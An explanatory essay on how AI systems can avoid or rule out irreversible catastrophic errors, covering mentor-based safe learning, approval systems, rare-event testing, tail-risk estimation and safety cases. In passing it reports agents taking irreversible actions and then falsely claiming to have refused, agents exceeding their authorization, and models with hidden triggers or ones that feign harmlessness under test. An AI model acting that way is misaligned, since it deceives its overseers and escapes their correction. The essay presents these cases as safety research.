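Whether people can repair a loss also depends on what they prepared and how much they are willing to spend. A deleted database may ruin a company, but a backup reduces the loss to a nuisance. A later spacecraft might in principle have repaired Viking 1, but an old weather station would hardly have justified another such mission. The two Viking missions cost $1.06 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *Viking 1 and 2, NASA's first Mars landers*.

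Insurance can make some severe financial losses recoverable. Suppose 10,000 companies use warehouse robots, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a $50 million accident that would bankrupt it. Together they can expect one accident a year, so each could insure itself for about $5,000 a year plus the insurer's costs. An insurer with $250 million could pay for five accidents, and if accidents are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is only about 0.06%. The companies can then budget for a potentially ruinous error as a regular expense and learn from one another's accidents.

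Insurance works only if the errors are not strongly correlated. If every company uses the same model and an update makes all the robots fail at once, the losses would total $500 billion and bankrupt the insurer. The insurer also needs a reasonable estimate of the risk, which is hard to make for a new system that has never had a serious accident. And after a death, insurance can only compensate the family.

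Plaut and colleagues' examples of catastrophe include serious medical errors, crashes of robotic vehicles and discriminatory sentencing. A court can only partly correct a discriminatory sentence. It can release the person and pay compensation, but it can't give back the years they spent in prison.

Medical errors are harder to classify. Suppose an AI system recommends a fatal dose for one patient in 100,000, while doctors make such an error three times as often. Over a million patients, the system would cause 10 deaths instead of 30. The developer could study each death and reduce the number further, so trial and error would seem to work for the hospital. But the ten patients who died would not benefit from the improvement, which is why Short objects to counting harms and benefits only in the aggregate.

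The low-stakes bound offers little reassurance here, even though the hospital would survive every error. If ρ is one life and each correction takes effect before the next patient, the formula allows about 1,000 deaths in a million patients. The hospital may still be right to use the system, because fewer people would die with it. But it shouldn't wait until patients die to find the system's faults when a pharmacist could check unusual doses before a nurse gives them.

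## Can a system learn safely when some mistakes cannot be undone?

A learner can't tell whether an action is safe if it has never tried the action and has no other information about it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which a learner has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the learner has no information about which is which. It could find out by trying one, but it couldn't go back.

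*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example to show that no algorithm can solve the problem by itself. In one world, action A always earns a reward of 1, while action B earns nothing and leads to a trap, where the learner can never earn any reward again. In another world, A and B are swapped. If a learner chooses A first with probability p, then over T steps it loses on average at least (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so every learner loses on average at least half of the possible reward in one of the two worlds.

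Many learning algorithms explore by sometimes acting at random. If a learner does this on 1% of steps, and one of its two actions leads to a trap, it has a 0.5% chance of entering the trap at each step and a 99.3% chance of entering it within 1,000 steps. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees for a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Resets, prior knowledge and outside help

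Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that errors are reversible or that the learner can start over. Some researchers instead judge a learner only by how well it acts from its current state. By that standard, a learner in Hell has no further regret, because all its actions are equally bad.

Even a learner that can start again may repeat its worst mistakes. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning’s Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that neural networks that had learned to avoid a catastrophe later forgot how, because examples of it became rare in their training data. The researchers trained a second network, a "fear model", on a permanent store of dangerous situations to predict whether a catastrophe was close, and reduced the reward when it predicted one. This improved results on several Atari games, in which each lost life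 counted as a catastrophe. But the fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened, so it would do little to protect a surgical robot's first patient.

A developer can also tell the learner in advance what is safe. A factory could program a robot arm never to move while its safety door is open. This works for dangers someone has foreseen and can describe precisely, but much of what a surgeon or a driver knows is hard to write down. The remaining option is to let the learner ask a human expert for help.

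### Learning from a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* models this idea mathematically. At each step, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. It can't observe how risky an action was, so it learns about danger only from the mentor.

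Regret here is the added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of getting through a million decisions without a catastrophe and the learner has a 99.5% chance, the regret is 0.4 percentage points. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want regret to approach zero as the planned number of decisions, T, increases. They also want the learner to become self-sufficient, asking the mentor for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps. Because risk only accumulates during a run, a learner that expects a longer run has to be more careful from the start.

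To act without asking, the learner has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one as what the mentor would do there. If x is the current situation and x′ an earlier one, the two actions' chances of avoiding catastrophe in x differ by at most

L × (distance between x and x′).

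The number L measures how quickly the danger can change from one situation to the next. The learner must be able to measure how far apart two situations are, but it doesn't require the value of L.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Local generalization doesn't guarantee safety by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough, even when the mentor would never cause one.

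The proof divides the possible inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in another. For example, a learner might face a million sections, make 100 million decisions and ask 10,000 questions. Its questions can cover at most 1% of the sections, so it has to guess in the rest, where it is wrong about half the time.

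If inputs range from 0 to 1 and L is 1, a wrong action has at most a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and on average a one-in-four-million chance. But the learner takes about 50 million wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is less than one in 200,000.

The mentor in this proof follows a rule with a million unrelated parts, which nobody could learn from a few examples. The paper's positive theorem excludes such mentors by assuming that the mentor's rule belongs to a known set that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. Either the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", so an opponent can't concentrate them on a few troublesome values. If local generalization also holds, there is an algorithm whose total regret and share of steps spent asking the mentor both approach zero.

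### The algorithm in a hospital

Suppose a hospital's system chooses between a full and a reduced dose of a drug, based on a score from 0 to 100 for how well a patient's kidneys work. The doctor gives the full dose at scores of 60 or more. The system knows only that the doctor uses some whole number as a cutoff, so it gives each possible cutoff a weight. For each patient, it follows these steps:

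1. With a small probability, it asks the doctor regardless of the score, and reduces the weight of every cutoff that would have given a different dose.
2. Otherwise, it picks a cutoff at random, with heavier ones more likely, and works out which dose that cutoff recommends.
3. It searches a list of earlier patients for one who received the same dose from the doctor and had a score within 5 points. If it finds one, it gives the dose.
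4. If it doesn't, it asks the doctor, and adds the patient and the doctor's choice to the list.

The table shows six patients who don't happen to trigger a random question.

| Patient's score | Recommended dose | Nearest patient on the list with that dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Full | None | The doctor gives the full dose |
| 77 | Full | 80 | The system gives the full dose |
| 30 | Full | 80 | The doctor gives the reduced dose |
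| 78 | Reduced | 30 | The doctor gives the full dose |
| 62 | Full | 78 | The doctor gives the full dose |
| 58 | Full | 62 | The system gives the full dose, which is wrong |

The system picked a bad cutoff for the patient with a score of 78, but it asked the doctor because no similar patient had received the reduced dose. It gave the last patient the wrong dose because a similar patient had received the full one.

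Local generalization limits the danger of each such mistake. If L is one in 100,000 per point, the wrong dose for a patient within 5 points of an earlier one adds at most 5 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe. The random questions limit how often these mistakes occur, because they take weight away from bad cutoffs. If the system makes 50 mistakes, together they add at most 0.25 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. For a longer run, the system would require a closer match than 5 points. Each mistake would then be less dangerous, but the system would ask the doctor more often.

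### Earning rewards as well as staying safe

Most systems have to do more than avoid catastrophe. A delivery robot that never leaves the depot is safe but useless. Plaut and colleagues therefore extended the result in 2025 to learners that also collect rewards and whose actions determine which situations they meet next. Some of those actions may be irreversible, and the learner never gets to start again.

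The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first starts with an ordinary online learner, which receives the right answer after every decision, and produces a learner that queries the answer at random steps and trains only on those. If the new learner queries one step in ten, the bound on its average number of mistakes becomes ten times as large, so the halving algorithm's limit of 19 becomes 190.

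The second reduction adds the hospital system's rule of asking when a situation is unfamiliar. The extra risk is then at most the number of mistakes times L times the largest distance that still counts as familiar.

The third reduction shows that a learner with this safety guarantee also collects almost as much reward as its mentor, with no change to the algorithm. If the learner is very unlikely to leave the mentor's path, it will mostly meet the same situations as the mentor. For example, if the total chance of straying over 1,000 steps is 1% and the reward for each step is at most 1, the learner collects at most about 10 less reward than the mentor on average.

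A learner can do worse than the mentor by ending up in worse situations or by choosing worse actions once there, and this part of the proof separates the two losses. A learner that goes to Hell acts no worse there than the mentor would, but it loses almost everything by being there.

Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee for a learner that faces infinitely many possible situations, some impossible to leave. The learner's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

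### How long would it take?

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bounds on total regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The hospital system uses one number, the kidney score, so n is 1. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Growth in regret and questions | Increase in steps needed to cut average regret tenfold | Share of steps with a question after a trillion steps |
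|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10⁴ times | 0.1% |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10⁶ times | 1% |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 10¹² times | 10% |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10²² times | 28% |

With n = 10, average regret falls in proportion to T^(−1/22), so cutting it tenfold takes 10²² times as many steps. A system making 400 million decisions a day would need about 68 billion years to make 10²².

Progress is slow because the learner needs examples from every region of the space of possible situations. Dividing the kidney score into bands of 5 points gives 20 kinds of patient to ask about. Ten such scores would give 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion. An earlier result for learners that can recover from every error has the same exponent, so irreversible errors do not cause the slowness.

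These are worst-case bounds, and a real system might do much better. Real patients would fall into only a small fraction of the ten trillion combinations, and a hospital could start with records of its doctors' past decisions. Plaut and colleagues suggest using such data to improve the bounds. They also say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to compute a very large collection of candidate rules.

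Even in the easiest case, n = 1, the formula gives about 32,000 questions for a million decisions. If each took a minute, the mentor would spend about 530 hours answering them.

### Bad advice and false familiarity

The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so a learner that perfectly copies a careless mentor is as likely as that mentor to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that every high-stakes use needs a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such person exists, it may be better not to use the system.

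The learner also has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a system that compared the spots by size would treat them as nearly identical even though their risks were very different.

Missing information can cause the same failure. Two patients may have identical kidney scores, but one may have an allergy missing from the system's data. The system treats the patients as identical and gives the drug without requesting help. Improving how it compares scores would not prevent this, because the difference isn't in the data. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the learner can observe everything relevant about its situation.

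A developer could make the system ask whenever it has the slightest doubt, but a mentor with more questions to answer might give each one less thought. The theory assumes that the mentor follows the same rule however many questions the learner asks.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

A learner can also be cautious without measuring similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised learner that considers many models of the world and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

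A delivery robot, for example, has three models of a new bridge, with probabilities of 70%, 26% and 4%. Crossing the bridge earns 0.9 under the first model, 0.8 under the second, and 0 under the third, in which the bridge collapses. The usual road earns 0.6 under all three. If β is 0.95, the robot considers only the first two models, which together cover 96%, and takes the bridge. If β is 0.99, it has to consider the third model too, so it takes the road.

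The learner can also let a mentor choose the action. It may defer when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the worst case of the learner's own plan, and it always defers when every plan has a worst case of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never be the first to cause any given event, even if its designers never thought of that event. The proof compares the true model of the world with one that is identical until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, the models make the same predictions, so the evidence can't distinguish them. If the learner is pessimistic enough to keep considering the second model, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero.

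Let q be the probability that the learner gives this second model at the start. The chance that the learner ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/q.

If q is one in a billion, β must be within one part in 100 billion of 1 to keep this chance below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which could make the learner much more confident in the true model.

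The theorem applies to both harmful and beneficial events, so a very pessimistic learner might also avoid a valuable discovery. But the learner doesn't have to copy its mentor exactly. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin and one action earns more, the learner eventually chooses the better one more than half the time.

In the long run, Cohen and Hutter's learner does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help, but the theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. The calculations are also impractical unless the set of models is very simple.

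Kosoy gets more definite bounds by assuming a finite list of hypotheses and a finite number of situations. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The learner plans as if one plausible hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still being considered, the advisor might also take it. Otherwise, it leaves the decision to the advisor. This learner can far outperform an advisor who picks safe actions at random.

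For a horizon of a million steps, Kosoy's formulas give about 32 delegations and a regret of about 32,000, ignoring constant factors. But those factors grow with the number of hypotheses raised to the power of 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, both figures would be at least 30,000 times larger, and neither bound would be useful for a run of that length.

### Harmless trials

A bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. Suppose it can turn any decision into a harmless trial, in which an overseer assesses the chosen action without carrying it out. The trial reveals how useful and how dangerous the action would have been, but the learner earns no reward from it.

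Standard regret bounds for bandits grow with the largest possible loss, so they become enormous if a catastrophe is as bad as losing 10²⁰ ordinary rewards. The learner can avoid this by limiting the penalty for danger in its calculations and running more trials on options that seem more dangerous. If an option seems dangerous enough, the learner runs a trial every time it chooses that option.

Over T decisions, the regret and the number of trials then grow roughly like T^(5/6), however bad a catastrophe would be. Ignoring constants, a million decisions would need about 100,000 trials, and the total chance of catastrophe would be at most about 10⁻¹⁴.

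This figure depends on what the learner knows at the start. The learner needs estimates of danger that are never too low and whose total is too high by at most a constant factor. Someone would have to produce these estimates for catastrophes that may never have happened. The learner also needs an option that is always safe. For a program that manages email, doing nothing is usually safe, but a car on a motorway can't simply stop.

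### Asking people to approve an agent's actions

Developers of AI agents already use a simpler form of asking for help. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT have permission systems that can stop an agent from using a tool until someone approves. This person only judges actions the agent proposes, whereas the mentor in the theory chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise that a series of actions will end in disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken them.

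*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested how well people judge agents' requests. Participants saw a conventional approval prompt, a log of the agent's earlier actions, or a display with the same facts as the log but focused on the consequences.

| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
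| Log of earlier actions | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 |
| Display of consequences | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 |

With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The display may have been better than the log, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Even with the display, people approved 24% of unsafe requests. That rate would make catastrophes only about four times less likely, while the risks in high-stakes uses may need to fall by a factor of thousands. The protection would be weaker still if an agent could ask again after a refusal. If each request had an independent 24% chance of approval, an agent that could ask up to five times would get approval about 75% of the time.

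An agent that asks for approval also has to respect the answer. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three language models on 100 customer service cases each, running every case twice, once with the proposed action approved and once with it refused. Each model completed between 96 and 100 of the approved actions and none of the refused ones. With only 100 refusals per model, the true rate at which a model carries out refused actions could still be as high as 3.7%. The result is encouraging for routine retail work but weak evidence about actions that must never happen without approval.

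Agents do worse when they have to work out the limits of their authority themselves. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents completed their tasks without exceeding their authorization in about 75% of runs on one part of the benchmark. The other 25% includes runs where an agent failed to finish, so it doesn't show how often agents overstepped.

An agent can also recognise a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act, which may become clear only after several steps. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused the task, so a person who read only the final message would think that nothing had happened.

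Ordinary software can ensure that approval comes before an irreversible action. *Guarded Commits* proposes making approval a required step in the program that runs the agent, so that the agent cannot take such an action without a recorded decision. For example, before an agent merges code into a protected branch, a reviewer would examine the changes and test results, and the system would record the decision. *Guarded Commits* also points out that when approval happens in a separate system, the log may include the approval but not the evidence the reviewer saw. That evidence would help investigators find out whether the reviewer missed a warning or never received one.

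Such a barrier covers only the actions its designers know to be irreversible. The commands that ended contact with Viking 1 were meant to change how its batteries charged, so a rule requiring special approval for commands to move the antenna might not have covered them.

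## Can a catastrophic error be ruled out before release?

A developer who can't let a catastrophe happen and then learn from it has to find out before release whether a system could cause one. Testing the system many times can show that catastrophic errors are rare, but a widely used system can make rare errors every day.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model has an unknown probability p of making a catastrophic error on each request. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

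(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3 in 1,000. The table applies the rule to a model that answers a billion requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors per day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
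| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion | 0.003, or about one a year |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but these tests can't show that. For the chance of any catastrophe in ten years to be at most 1%, the expected number over those years has to be at most about 0.01. If no catastrophe occurs in testing, the developer can conclude only that the expected number is at most 3 over the same number of requests. The tests would therefore have to cover 300 times as many requests as the model will answer in those ten years, or 3,000 years' worth of requests.

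Someone also has to recognise every failure. A person spending one minute on each answer would need about eight working years to check a million.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

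Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's figure. But that figure assumes no deaths, and federal data described in the Arizona Daily Star's *Data* include one death in a September 2025 crash involving a Waymo car. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road, and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's own comparisons include crashes regardless of who caused them, and counting this death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

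The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, it puts the reduction at 95%, from 58 to about three. A number that small could partly reflect luck, but even if Waymo's cars would normally have had eight such crashes, their rate would still be 86% lower than that of human drivers.

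Waymo built the human benchmark itself and applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes because some go unreported. Without the correction, the reduction would still be more than 70%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, made an independent comparison over about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's cars tended to use slower streets than human drivers did, which probably made their crashes less severe. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over an attentive driver would be smaller.

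Waymo's cars therefore seem to be considerably safer than average human drivers on the roads they use, but this doesn't rule out a rare, serious fault. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that aggregate figures can understate unusual cases. For example, a car that illegally passes a school bus doesn't appear in the crash figures unless it crashes. The mileage also goes back to 2019 and covers many versions of the software. If a new version introduces a fault, the miles driven with older versions provide no evidence about it.

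### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers set much stricter targets. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the standard for the most critical functions as a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. With 10,000 machines it would still take 34 years, and any significant change to the software would require starting the test again.

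Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why redundancy doesn't get around the problem. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers could check each program's failure rate with 3,000 hours of testing. But the calculation depends on the programs failing independently, and engineers can't confirm that without testing them together for about as long as they would have had to test a single program.

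Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what an engineer should believe after watching a program run for t hours without a failure. If the engineer started with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that the program also survives the next s hours is

t / (t + s).

If an engineer has no prior reason to trust a program, a year without failure gives it an even chance of running for another year without failing. For 99% confidence in the next ten years, the engineer would need 990 years of failure-free running. An engineer with good reasons to trust the design could start with more confidence and need less testing. But most of the final confidence would then come from those reasons, so they would have to be sound.

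Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Engineers can check a program thoroughly against its requirements and still miss a danger that the requirements leave out.

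### When use differs from the tests

The rule of three also assumes that requests after release resemble the tests. Suppose a developer runs a million tests without a failure, and 100 of them involve medical emergencies. The overall error rate is probably below 3 in a million, but the limit for emergencies is 3% because it rests on only 100 tests. If emergencies later make up 1% of a billion daily requests, the model could make 300,000 errors a day on them, 100 times the 3,000 that the overall limit implied for all requests.

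A developer who knows about the change can recalculate the limit, as here. But tests that included no emergencies would provide no limit for emergencies. Waymo's record has similar gaps. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison with human drivers excludes motorways and covers cities where it rarely snows. The record is therefore weak evidence about driving on a motorway in a blizzard, even if it grows to a billion miles.

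Users may also look for failures. If one request in a trillion makes a model reveal how to build a weapon, random tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that request can reuse it and share it with others.

### Forecasting from the riskiest answers

A pass-or-fail result leaves out useful information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can calculate its chance of giving a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to do so. Two models might both pass 1,000 tests even though one had at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing any of them and the other came close to failing several.

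Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict what will happen when many more people use the model. For each test query, they calculate or estimate the chance p of a harmful answer. They then look at the riskiest queries and measure how quickly the highest p rises as the number of queries grows. Their method assumes that for these queries the quantity

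−ln(−ln p)

rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. In practice, every tenfold increase in queries divides the number of zeros in the riskiest query's odds by the same factor. The table gives an invented example in which that factor is two.

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in a trillion |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in a million |
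| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 32 |

A developer who only counted harmful answers to the first 1,000 queries would find none and might release the model. According to the forecast, however, the riskiest of a million queries would have about a 3% chance of getting a harmful answer, so a user who sent it 100 times would probably get at least one.

The researchers tested their forecasts on up to a thousand times more queries than they had used to make them. For misuse, such as help with making dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is accurate enough to reveal many problems before release, but less useful for showing that a model is safe, because a forecast that is ten times too low could make an unacceptable risk look acceptable.

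The method also assumes that the trend continues. If a model behaves dangerously only when it sees a particular password, ordinary queries won't come gradually closer to triggering the behaviour, so a forecast based on their probabilities would miss it.

### Estimating the risk from inside the model

A hidden trigger might still leave traces in the model's internal calculations. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes using these calculations to estimate tail risk, the probability of very rare and very harmful outputs, without finding an input that causes one.

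The proposal's example is an AI engineering assistant with a detector that flags any suggestion likely to cause large-scale harm. Suppose the detector flags a suggestion only if it scores too high on 20 different measures at once. Researchers might find that each high score depends on a feature inside the assistant that is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could measure a probability that small by testing. But independence matters as much here as it did for aircraft, because if a single cause activates all 20 features together, the true chance could be as high as one in 100.

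For a whole network, the centre describes a method that works through the layers in order:

1. Describe the range of possible inputs by a simple probability distribution, such as a bell curve for each number and the correlations between them.
2. Calculate how the next layer would change this distribution, and approximate the result by another simple distribution.
3. Repeat this for every layer, including those of the detector.
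4. Read off the probability that the detector flags the output.

Each approximation can lose information. A bell curve may describe typical inputs well but be badly wrong about extremely rare ones, which are the only ones that matter here.

The centre hopes that even rough estimates could reveal a model that pretends to be harmless during testing. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for an opportunity and do something harmful. These mistakes might be too rare for testers to see, but they would still make the model's probability of catastrophe much higher than that of a model without harmful aims. The estimate would only need to be good enough to distinguish the two.

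In its early experiments, the centre had not beaten importance sampling, an established method that does depend on finding dangerous inputs. Researchers who use it test suspicious inputs more often than they occur in real use, then give each one less weight. If a type of input is a million times more common in the tests than in real use, each failure on it counts as a millionth of a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024) compared the two approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input would make small language models, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular unlikely token. They ran about 4 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each approach could use only 65,536 inputs. With that many random inputs, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output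 even once is about 6%. Both approaches did better than simple random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Choosing an unlikely token is much simpler than suggesting a disastrous engineering project, and the models were tiny. The centre also acknowledges that nobody knows how to build the detector its proposal assumes. The detector would have to catch most catastrophic suggestions and still allow for a useful assistant that almost never triggers it. Estimating tail risk from a model's internals is therefore still at the research stage, and developers can't yet rely on it when they decide whether to release a model.

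### Training against the worst cases

A developer can try to eliminate the risk of catastrophe through training instead of measuring it. One proposal from 2016 relies on a judge who can recognise a catastrophic decision in an invented situation. Before each real task, the developer searches for situations in which the system would make such a decision. If the search finds one, the developer trains the system not to make that decision and searches again. The system starts the task only when a search finds none.

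Developers could rule out catastrophic errors in any system able to learn from the examples if they searched every possible situation for failures and trained the system on the ones they found. But the number of possible situations grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can check them all. In practice, developers use adversarial training, in which people or another model look for situations that make the system fail.

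New kinds of failure get harder to find as testing goes on. Suppose a developer finds the Nth kind 2ᴺ seconds after testing begins. The developer would know of 16 kinds after a day, 24 after a year and only 34 after a thousand years. After release, millions of users could between them come across a 35th.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training in 2022. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used a language model that continued stories, and treated any continuation in which someone was injured as a stand-in for a catastrophe. They trained a classifier to block these continuations. Contractors then tried to write examples with injuries that the classifier would miss, some of them using software that suggested which words to change, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the examples that worked.

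After this training, the average time contractors took to find a new failure about doubled, from 20 minutes to 44 without the software and from 13 to 26 with it. The classifier did as well on ordinary stories as before.

The researchers had hoped for a classifier that almost never let an injury through, but they fell well short. At a rate of one failure every 26 minutes, 1,000 people searching for an hour each would find about 2,300 failures. Redwood later said its first announcement of the results had been too positive. Redwood went on to study AI control, which aims to prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it.

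Testers also can't trigger some failures. A model might misbehave only when it sees convincing evidence that it has escaped human control, and testers might be unable to fake that evidence. Relaxed adversarial training doesn't require the adversary to produce a complete situation. The adversary could, for instance, alter the model's internal activity to resemble what such evidence would cause. But an adversary with too much freedom can make any model fail, including in ways that no real situation could. The Alignment Research Center hopes its estimates of tail risk will help with this problem.

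A developer could also try to prove mathematically that no input leads to a catastrophic output. This is very hard for large models, and it requires a precise definition of "catastrophic". Researchers can write one for a robot arm that must stay behind a line, but not for an assistant that must never give disastrous advice.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

None of these methods is sufficient by itself, so engineers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketched this kind of argument for an AI research agent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still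 new.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to recommend doses and wants the chance that a fatal dose reaches a patient to be below one in 100 million per prescription. Testing the model alone would take 300 million prescriptions without a fatal recommendation. The hospital instead tests it on 300,000 and finds no fatal recommendations, so the rate is probably below one in 100,000. It then adds a simple program that blocks any dose above a maximum for the patient's weight, and tries 3,000 dangerous doses on it. The program blocks them all, so it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 100 million, with about a thousandth of the testing.

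The multiplication is valid only if the program catches the model's real mistakes as often as it caught the test doses. If a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, the model may recommend too high a dose and the program may accept it, because both use the same wrong weight. If this leads to a fatal dose in one prescription in a million, the true risk is at least 100 times the hospital's target.

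Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a defeater. Whoever makes the safety case has to answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. The hospital could answer this one by having scales send the weight directly to both programs, but then it would have to consider the possibility of faulty scales. People still have to judge which doubts matter, but a safety case makes their judgement visible to others who may disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers, since people who want to release a system can easily write a long document that supports releasing it.

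They also ask assessors to judge separately how safe the system is and how confident they are in that assessment. A claim that a system fails once in a billion hours gives little assurance if there is a one-in-ten chance that the argument for it is wrong. Suppose the system would fail once in 1,000 hours if the argument were wrong. The overall chance of failure in the first hour would then be about one in 10,000, almost all of it from that possibility.

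The dose-checking program is what Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard. A guard is most useful where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by monitoring a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without following every reaction in its core. Similarly, a hospital can check a dose without understanding the model that recommended it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of such protection, with plans for recovery if they fail, and criticise existing AI safety frameworks for relying instead on weak tests and on adjustments to the model itself.

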